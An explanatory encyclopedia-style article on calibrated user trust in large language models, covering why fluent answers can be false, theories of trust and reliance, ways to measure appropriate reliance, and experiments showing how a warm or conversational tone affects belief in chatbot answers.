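# Calibrated user trust in large language model outputs

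## What does it mean for trust in an LLM's answer to be calibrated?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand. Researchers first developed the idea for people who supervise machines, such as pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. It now applies to anyone who asks a question of a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user with calibrated trust believes the model on the kinds of questions it usually gets right and doubts it on the kinds it often gets wrong.

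### Why fluent answers can be false

An LLM predicts which words come next in a text. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of writing until its predictions fit the patterns there. In post-training, they steer it towards answering questions and following instructions, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the finished model works from a mathematical summary of all its training texts, with a little random variation in the choice of each word, rather than retrieving its answer from any one of them. As a result, an answer can read well and still be wrong. Google's chatbot Bard once credited the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken such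 a picture in 2004.

This is usually called hallucination, which OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* defines as a plausible but false statement from a language model. In the research paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

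Their explanation starts from the difference between facts that follow a pattern and facts that do not. Spelling has regularities, so a model that has processed enough text rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a thousand other people's birthdays don't help a model predict Kalai's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true.

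Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the standard tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalizing errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise a model's score on average only if it were more than 90% likely to be right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, adds that the problem persists in the best models despite remedies such as letting them search for sources.

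Some tests penalize wrong answers, including Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of hard factual questions. The leading model in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. It therefore gives a false answer to more than half of the questions it fails to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a false answer to only 4% of such questions and declines or partly answers the rest. A user needs to know both how many questions a model can answer and whether it tends to decline or give a false answer when it can't.

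### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automatic systems. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the system provides. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves trust, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

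Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa to change planes in a certain country, and it says she doesn't. She has doubts but boards because the gate is closing, so she relies on the answer with very little trust in it. Her brother gets the same answer for his own trip and believes it completely, but his employer requires staff to confirm such things with the consulate. He trusts the answer without relying on it, because he waits for the consulate's reply before booking. The chatbot's trustworthiness here is a matter of how often it gets that country's transit rules right, which doesn't depend on her doubt or his confidence.

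Lee and See distinguish the attitude of trust from the act of relying on a system because factors such as time pressure, workload and people's confidence in their own ability also affect whether they rely on it. A researcher who observes only that someone accepted an answer therefore can't tell how much they trusted it.

### Overtrust, distrust and the finer grain

Lee and See plot trust against a system's real capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where the two match. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust lies below the diagonal and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. With a chatbot, overtrust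 tends to produce overreliance (accepting answers that are wrong) and distrust tends to produce underreliance (rejecting answers that are right). *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust as a condition with neither misuse nor disuse.

Being right on average is not enough, though, and Lee and See add two further measures. The first, resolution, is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose someone uses two chatbots, one correct on 95% of her questions and the other on 55%, and expects about three right answers in four from each. Her trust is right on average, but it has no resolution because it is the same for both chatbots. Differences between models can be larger than that. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and explicitly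 allowed them to answer that the species was unknown. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for one model to 92% for another.

Specificity describes how closely trust is tied to a particular task or time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts a chatbot to translate a letter but doubts the same chatbot on local history. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system or the situation changes. This is hard for LLM users because the systems change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its knowledge test in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, with about as many wrong answers as right ones. The score of 67 came a year later, on a revised test without the questions that the company had removed for having become too easy. Users who had good reason to distrust LLMs in 2025 may now rely on them too little if their trust hasn't changed.

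Hoff and Bashir's 2015 framework divides a person's trust into three kinds, according to its source. Dispositional trust is a person's standing tendency to trust. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as how busy the person is and how much is at stake. Learned trust comes from experience of the system and from its reputation. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak et al. (2017) single out this framework for its detail on the field of use.

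According to Lee and See's review, a person's disposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as they gain experience. A trusting disposition is also not a sign of gullibility. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the failures of a system whose reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See call this result unexpected and tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. One laboratory result on older automation can't settle whether that explanation is right, but it is a reason not to equate suspicion with calibrated trust.

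### A calibrated user and a calibrated model

Calibrated trust is a property of a person, but engineers also use "calibrated" in a different sense to describe the model itself. A model is calibrated to the extent that the confidence it computes or states matches how often it is correct. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, whose 70% forecasts of rain should be followed by rain about 70% of the time.

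A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that for arbitrary facts it must do so at a certain rate. The later paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can decline to. Leaving out some terms that shrink as the training data and the number of possible wrong answers grow, the bound is

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \delta$$

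Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model outputs the answers it gives fairly high probability and how often those answers appear in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and then the error rate can't fall much below sr. A model that never errs must therefore have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very poorly.

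Users' trust can be badly calibrated even when the model is well calibrated. The model may give a date a 40% chance of being right but print only the date, without showing the reader that figure. The version people use has also been through post-training, which can make the model itself less well calibrated. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show confidence on multiple-choice questions tracking accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely after it.

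Conversely, a user's trust can be calibrated even when the model's stated confidence is uninformative. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) imagine a program that judges credit risk and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that it does well on some groups of applicants and badly on others. The program's accuracy has not changed, but a loan officer who has learned the pattern can now tell when to believe it. Similarly, a programmer may know that a chatbot's suggestions work for a popular software library and fail for an obscure one, even though the chatbot sounds equally confident about both.

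### Why LLMs are harder to judge than an autopilot

An autopilot has few functions, so its operator can learn how well each one performs. In the position paper *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that this doesn't hold for LLMs. People use them for tasks ranging from looking up facts to getting marriage advice, and this breadth can create the illusion that they are competent at all of them.

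Skill at one task is also poor evidence of skill at another. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. A related model that spells the word out step by step gets the correct answer, one. Part of the reason for the error is that LLMs process text in chunks of several letters, which a user can't tell from reading a competent essay by the same model. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to predict how an LLM would do in one field from its successes and failures in another. Accuracy also varies with the user. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that cultural and other biases affect how well models perform across languages and cultures, so a model that has been reliable for one user may not be reliable for another.

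A false sentence from an LLM can have the same grammar and polish as a true one, so it may lack the visible signs of error that a faulty instrument can give, such as flickering or contradicting a neighbouring instrument. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and a year, none of them correct. One of the false titles, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", sounds plausible for such a dissertation.

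Trust in long answers is also harder to assess, because a reader may accept the general point of an answer but reject a particular claim. Questions about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer at all. In such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking whether the person achieved what they wanted, with their well-being intact. That is sensible, but it stretches the concept of calibration, which requires trust to match reliability, because reliability is hard to define when there is no correct answer.

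### What is at stake

Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as behaviour, usually unintended, and sort its harms by who suffers them and how soon. Some harms are immediate. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that an LLM had invented. Programmers who accept suggested code without checking it can release software with security holes, and patients or doctors can act on a wrong diagnosis. Over longer periods, people may lose the skills they need to catch errors. Across a society, institutions that rely on the same system can fail together, and writing may become more alike. The paper cites randomised experiments in which people who wrote with an LLM's help produced less varied ideas.

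It also answers three objections. The first is that the documented cases are few and isolated. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that researchers lack valid ways to measure overreliance on LLMs, and that waiting for proof is unwise when the damage may build up slowly. This explains why the evidence is thin, but it doesn't add any. The court filing did happen, but lasting loss of skill is still mostly a forecast. The second objection is that the problem will fade as models improve. They reply that errors become harder to spot as outputs become more convincing. This argument is stronger, since someone who finds a mistake only once a month has little reason to keep checking. The third objection is that the matter can be left to regulation and education. They reply that a regulator can't enforce a limit on something nobody can measure.

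Underreliance is also harmful, because people who ignore accurate advice miss its benefits. Trusting all LLM answers less would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

### Trust, or only reliance?

Some philosophers think the phrase "trust in an LLM" is a mistake. *Trust and generative AI* (Zhu, 2024) quotes Annette Baier's classic argument that to trust others is to rely on "their good will toward one, as distinct from their dependable habits". A person can rely on a shelf to hold books, but the shelf doesn't betray anyone if it collapses. If an LLM has no will, people can only rely on it, whatever they feel towards it. Marchal and colleagues cite philosophers who raise a related objection about testimony, denying that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate, as a human witness does.

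Marchal and colleagues take the opposite view, drawing on reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably leads to truth. By that standard, a system's outputs deserve belief as long as they track the truth, and the system need not understand or intend anything. Lee and See's definition of trust also covers machines, because it requires only that an agent help with a person's goals. They add that people respond socially to technology and that trust guides how they use it. This does not refute Baier, because a critic can accept that people trust technology and still call that trust misplaced.

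Jacovi and colleagues take a position between these. They argue that all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep to some contract, stated or implied, such as "the answer will be correct" or "it will not discriminate by race". The user must also accept a risk for this to count as trust. They reserve the word "trust" for systems to which the user attributes something like human intent, and allow that "reliance" may be the better word for other automation. Because this distinction depends on the user's perception, the theory doesn't need to settle whether the machine has a mind.

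Their most useful idea is warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. The test is whether the user's trust would fall if the model were made worse. If the user trusts the model because of a polished interface, that trust would not fall, so it is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Such a user has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. Warranted trust therefore requires more than a match between trust and reliability at one moment. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

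Zhu rejects the choice between trusting AI and relying on it, and argues instead that generative AI shapes how open people are to the world. This view is close to the posthumanist objections to dividing user from tool. Carson and colleagues would replace trust with "hopeful skepticism", which in practice means using the systems while checking for errors and bias.

Much of the research on calibration still applies whichever side is right. If Baier's test is correct, studies of "trust" in LLMs are studies of confidence in dependable habits, and that confidence can still be too high or too low. The dispute matters more for blame. Jacovi and colleagues note that a contract implies an obligation on the developer. The traveller who is turned back at the border for lack of a visa may therefore have a grievance against the company, even if it makes no sense to feel betrayed by its chatbot.

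## How can calibrated trust be measured?

Measuring calibrated trust requires measuring both how much a person trusts a system and how often the system is right on the same task. Accuracy is fairly easy to measure when the questions have known answers. To measure trust, researchers ask people how much they trust the system, watch whether they act on its answers, or have them estimate the chance that each answer is right. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

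### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

In a typical questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with a few statements about the system. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. People's answers to the four were consistent with one another, so the scale seems to measure a single attitude.

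A high trust rating doesn't show whether a user's trust is calibrated, because the rating doesn't account for the system's accuracy. Six out of seven could be too low for one chatbot and too high for another. Knowing the accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem, because accuracy and trust ratings have no common unit. Nobody can say whether a system that is right 80% of the time should get a five or a six. A single rating for the whole system also can't show whether trust rises and falls with the quality of the answers, which Lee and See call resolution.

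Self-reported scores are also only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI and more intention to rely on it did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with scores accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. People who made more use of the evidence behind the advice reported relying on the AI less, so a low score may reflect careful checking rather than rejection of the system.

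*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty of them also used questionnaires. The review concludes that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

Behavioural measures can mislead as well. Eight of the experiments recorded how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's, and eight how often people switched to the AI's answer. Neither measure takes into account whether the AI was right. The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, was the accuracy of people's final decisions, but anyone with an accurate AI can score well by accepting all its answers. Questionnaires are also a more direct way to study trust as an attitude, since people can act on advice they doubt, as the traveller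 with the visa question did.

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

Twenty of the 22 experiments used a two-stage design, which comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. The participant first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer and either keeps her own or changes it.

The user's first answer, given before she sees the AI's, matters because people often agree with an AI that hasn't influenced them. If a chatbot says the capital of Australia is Canberra and the user agrees, her final answer is evidence that she relied on the chatbot only if she first gave a different answer, such as Sydney.

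When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the AI's estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

The weight of advice is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down.) Someone who guesses that two cities are 200 km apart, is told 300 km and settles on 250 km has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be the same if the true distance were 180 km, so it measures influence, not calibration.

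For answers that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates, both now common in this research. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the user starts wrong and the AI is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those in which the user starts right and the AI is wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times the user switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the user starts wrong and the AI is right}}$$

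$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times the user keeps her own right answer}}{\text{cases where the user starts right and the AI is wrong}}$$

Perfect reliance would give a RAIR and an RSR of 1. A low RAIR means underreliance, and a low RSR means overreliance. Both rates leave out cases where the user and the AI agree from the start. Ten of the reviewed experiments took this approach, but another ten used an older one that scores only the AI's advice and the final answer. If a user and an AI independently make the same mistake, the older approach counts it as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI only confirmed what the user already thought. The remaining two experiments used a scheme that covers every combination of initial answer, advice and final answer, and classifies the AI's influence on the person as helpful or harmful.

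Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict on each review, and the other also saw the words behind the verdict highlighted. Highlighting raised RAIR from about 30% to 39%, a borderline significant increase, while RSR stayed near 70%. The questionnaire did not detect this change, with average trust of 4.45 in the first group and 4.40 in the second. Across both groups, participants with higher trust scores had a slightly higher RAIR and a slightly lower RSR, meaning they accepted more of both the good and the bad advice.

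People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may cling to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept their participants' RAIR low. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that many real decisions have no separate stage in which people answer alone first. This is especially true with chatbots, where people often ask a question because they have no answer of their own. Raees and Papangelis also point out that most of these measures assume a fixed right answer that the user accepts or rejects. These measures don't fit a 600-word LLM reply well, because a reader may use half of it and rewrite the rest.

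### How less overreliance can mean more mistakes

The two rates can't simply be averaged, because they are usually based on different numbers of cases. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 50 questions. The user starts wrong and the AI is right on 40 of them, and the user starts right and the AI is wrong on the other 10. With a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.40, the user gets 30 + 4 = 34 answers right. The developer then adds a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and both rates move to 0.60. The average of the two rates rises from 0.575 to 0.60, but the user now gets only 24 + 6 = 30 answers right.

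| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 40) | 30 | 24 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 6 | 4 |
| Correct final answers (of 50) | 34 | 30 |

Overreliance has fallen by a third, but the user makes four more mistakes than before. Judged by overreliance alone, the warning would look like a success. It prevents two mistakes in the small group of cases, so it would have reduced the total only if it had caused fewer than two in the large group, which means keeping RAIR above 0.70.

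The result also depends on the mix of cases in which the AI is right and wrong. If the AI were wrong in 40 of the 50 disagreements and right in 10, the same change in the two rates would raise the expected number of correct answers from 23.5 to 30. Experimenters often choose this mix. The AI in the hotel study was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, to get enough errors to study. The final accuracy in such an experiment won't carry over to ordinary use, though the two rates may.

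Trade-offs of this kind occur in real experiments. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people given explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people given explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than people given no explanation. Whether explanations with examples help therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong when the user would have been right.

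Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone. The user in the example fails this standard with or without the warning, since she would have got 40 of the 50 right by always accepting the AI's answer. The participants in the hotel study also failed it, because advice didn't make them significantly more accurate than they were alone.

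### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

A user can lose points by accepting advice too often or too seldom overall. She can also accept it about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI, and they compare her with an imaginary ideal user who draws the best possible conclusions from the information available. The comparison needs four scores:

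- $R_\varnothing$ is the score from always following the AI or always ignoring it, whichever is better.
- $R$ is the ideal user's score when she decides case by case.
- $R^m$ is the ideal user's score when she has to accept advice exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose the best cases for it.
- $B$ is the real person's score.

The two losses are then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

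Dividing by $R - R_\varnothing$ expresses each loss as a multiple of what the best case-by-case judgement could add to a fixed policy.

This split explains how the warning affected the 50 disagreements. Suppose the ideal user could spot every error, so that $R$ is 50, and $R_\varnothing$ is 40. Before the warning, the real user accepted the AI's answer 36 times. An ideal user with 36 acceptances would accept only right answers and score 46. The reliance loss is therefore 0.4 and the discrimination loss 1.2. After the warning, the real user accepted only 28 answers, and an ideal user with 28 acceptances would score 38. The reliance loss rose to 1.2 and the discrimination loss fell to 0.8. The user got slightly better at choosing which advice to reject, but she rejected so much of it that she ended up worse off.

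The example also shows why the terminology is confusing. Before the warning, the user accepted six wrong answers, which is overreliance in the usual case-by-case sense. But she accepted 72% of the AI's answers when the ideal was 80%, so in Guo and colleagues' terms she was under-relying. Both descriptions are correct, but a designer who knew only the first might add the same warning that made things worse.

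Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers hadn't improved people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did accept advice too often, but that correcting the overall rate would have improved their results very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which advice to accept. The main estimate generously assumes an ideal user who makes the right choice in every case, but a more conservative version led to the same conclusions. These participants therefore needed help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and general advice to trust it less would have been of almost no use to them.

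Schoeffer and colleagues similarly distinguish the quantity of reliance from its quality, for decisions with two options. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and a user accepts 70% of its recommendations. She looks calibrated because her acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy, but her own accuracy could be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations she accepts. If she picks them at random, she will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if she accepted them all.

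They also describe two hypothetical aids for a user who accepts half of this AI's recommendations at random and is right half the time. With the first aid, she accepts 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, she accepts 90%, and the 10% she rejects are all correct too. Both aids raise her accuracy to 60%, even though her choice of what to accept is perfect with the first and her choice of what to reject is as bad as possible with the second.

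In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by between two and four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more likely to accept advice overall, which raises the score whenever most of the advice is right.

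### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Another approach is to ask people for a probability, such as a 70% chance that an answer is right. This puts trust on the same scale as accuracy, and researchers can then use the tools that engineers use for model calibration. The most common is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and then they average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

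$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a reader estimates the chance that each of 100 chatbot answers is right. She gives 60 of them a 90% chance, and 42 of those (70%) are right. She gives the other 40 a 50% chance, and 20 of those (50%) are right. Her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so a reader who was too doubtful by the same amount would also get 0.12.

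A low ECE isn't enough, for much the same reason that a matching rate of acceptance isn't. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to believe. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

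The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The reader in the example has an AUC of about 0.60, so her ratings only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones.

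Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, apply both ideas to people and models at once. Their calibration gap is the difference between how reliable people's confidence in a model's answers is and how reliable the model's own confidence is. Their discrimination gap is the difference between how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. With ECE and AUC as the measures, these become

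$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{ECE}_{\text{human}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{discrimination gap} = \text{AUC}_{\text{model}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{human}}$$

If the chatbot's own confidence had an ECE of 0.04 and an AUC of 0.75 on the same 100 answers, the reader's calibration gap would be 0.08 and her discrimination gap 0.15. A large gap means the model computes useful information about its reliability that doesn't reach the user.

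Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence by showing them a question with the model's explanation of its answer and asking how likely the answer was to be right. They measured the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". In one illustration, the model chooses a wrong option with 46% confidence, while the person is 95% confident that the choice is right.

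The researchers found that people usually overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may have contributed to this. They chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. A person who expected the chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would look overconfident here.

Closing both gaps completely would make the user only as good as the model at judging which answers are right, and models are still far from perfect at this. In the research that Yona and colleagues survey, models' confidence on factual questions typically has an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% would also withhold 52% of the right ones. A user who followed this model's confidence exactly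 would have to either accept many errors or reject many right answers.

### Choosing to rely before seeing the answer

In the methods so far, people judge an answer they can read, so their own knowledge of the subject affects the result. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) removes the answer to study everything around it. Participants play a trivia game with an AI agent. They see a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They then either rely on the agent or say they will look the answer up later. Relying on the agent gains points if it is right and loses points if it is wrong, and looking the answer up scores zero.

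The opening words are epistemic markers, which are phrases that show how sure a speaker is. They come from the output of nine deployed language models. Some are strong ("Undoubtedly it's..."), some moderate ("I believe it's...") and some weak ("It could be..."). People interpret such phrases very differently, so each participant plays with more than one agent, and the researchers compare each person's choices across agents. Afterwards, the participants rate how warm, competent and humanlike each agent was.

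In one experiment, two agents used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure", but one mixed them with more confident phrases and the other with less confident ones. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that otherwise sounded unsure. They seem to have judged each phrase against whatever else that agent had said. Yet they rated the unsure agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the confident one), and only 40% wanted to work with it again, against 74%. From a questionnaire alone, a researcher would have expected people to rely on the moderate phrases more when the confident agent used them.

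People also relied on moderate phrases more often for questions about college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for questions about law (49.6%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as calculating machines, which doesn't match how a chatbot produces text.

The best-known result is about friendliness. In the summary of their paper, which covers nine studies with 450 participants, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that phrases like "I'm happy to help!" make a model seem more competent and that people in turn rely on it 30% more. In the paper's 2024 preprint, the 30% is a difference between groups of participants, sorted by how much more or less competent they found the agent that used greetings. The greetings themselves raised reliance by only 1.68 percentage points on average, although they raised ratings of warmth by 33. The 30% difference is therefore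 a correlation between perceived competence and reliance, and the greetings can't have caused most of it.

The method isolates the effect of wording well, but it leaves out much of what people do with a chatbot. Someone who reads "I'm certain it's Riga" may know enough about the Baltic to object, but players of the game can't object or ask a follow-up question. The main result also measures how often people rely on an answer, whether or not they should, so a higher rate is bad only if the extra answers they accept tend to be wrong.

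The stakes are artificial as well. Points had no effect on participants' pay, and participants who chose to look something up didn't have to do it. Outside the laboratory, people might check less than they do in the game when they are busy, and more when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as missing a flight because of a wrong answer about a visa. All participants in the preprint's experiments were based in the United States and played in English, and Zhou and colleagues identify other languages and cultures as a gap for later work.

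## How do an LLM's tone and manner affect whether people believe it?

Checking an answer takes time and sometimes expertise, so people often judge it partly by how it reads, a mental shortcut that psychologists call a heuristic. A reader may take fluent prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject, or a friendly manner as a sign of good intentions. These are reasonable guesses about people, since someone who knows nothing about kidney disease usually can't write three smooth paragraphs on it. An LLM can write them whether or not the facts are right, so the same guesses are much less reliable for its answers.

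Checking everything isn't practical. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites research in which 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contained a claim worth checking. It also describes a comparison on 24 tasks in which people did no better with Microsoft's Bing Chat than with ordinary Bing search, but felt more successful and put in less effort. In another study it cites, several people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

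### Conversational delivery

A conversational manner can make even absurd claims more believable. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested this on 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each participant picked a prompt from a list and got an answer containing false information from either a highly conversational assistant or a less conversational one. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026).

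People who used the more conversational assistant found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by the negative machine heuristic, the perception that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. In their account, conversation keeps people from seeing the assistant this way. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because an earlier conference abstract of *Chat but Verify*, with the same design and number of participants, attributed the effect to a different heuristic, social presence, the sense of dealing with another person. Both could contribute.

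The experiment also tested a tool for checking whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. One group had no such tool, and a second saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third group had to click a verification button to continue, and a fourth could choose whether to click one. The icon alone made no difference to trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so it is hard to tell how much the optional button itself lowered their trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because participants were assigned to it at random.

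Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A drier assistant might reduce belief in true answers just as much. The verification tool is more likely to help people tell true answers from false ones, because its result depends on the evidence, but only an experiment that included true answers could show this.

### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues did include true answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three of the six. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used some emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could look things up, and a browser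 extension recorded the pages they visited.

Warmth had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on whether they checked an answer by questioning the chatbot further, consulting another AI tool or visiting other websites. But it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030). Accuracy could stay about the same because each question had four options, and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often chose another wrong one.

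In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot probably got more agreement whether its answer was right or wrong, though the effect across all answers together was not significant (p = 0.077). They conclude that warmth leads people to agree with a chatbot specifically when it is wrong. But warmth also nearly doubled the odds of accepting a right answer (p = 0.057). Only the effect on wrong answers met the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but the two effects were almost the same size.

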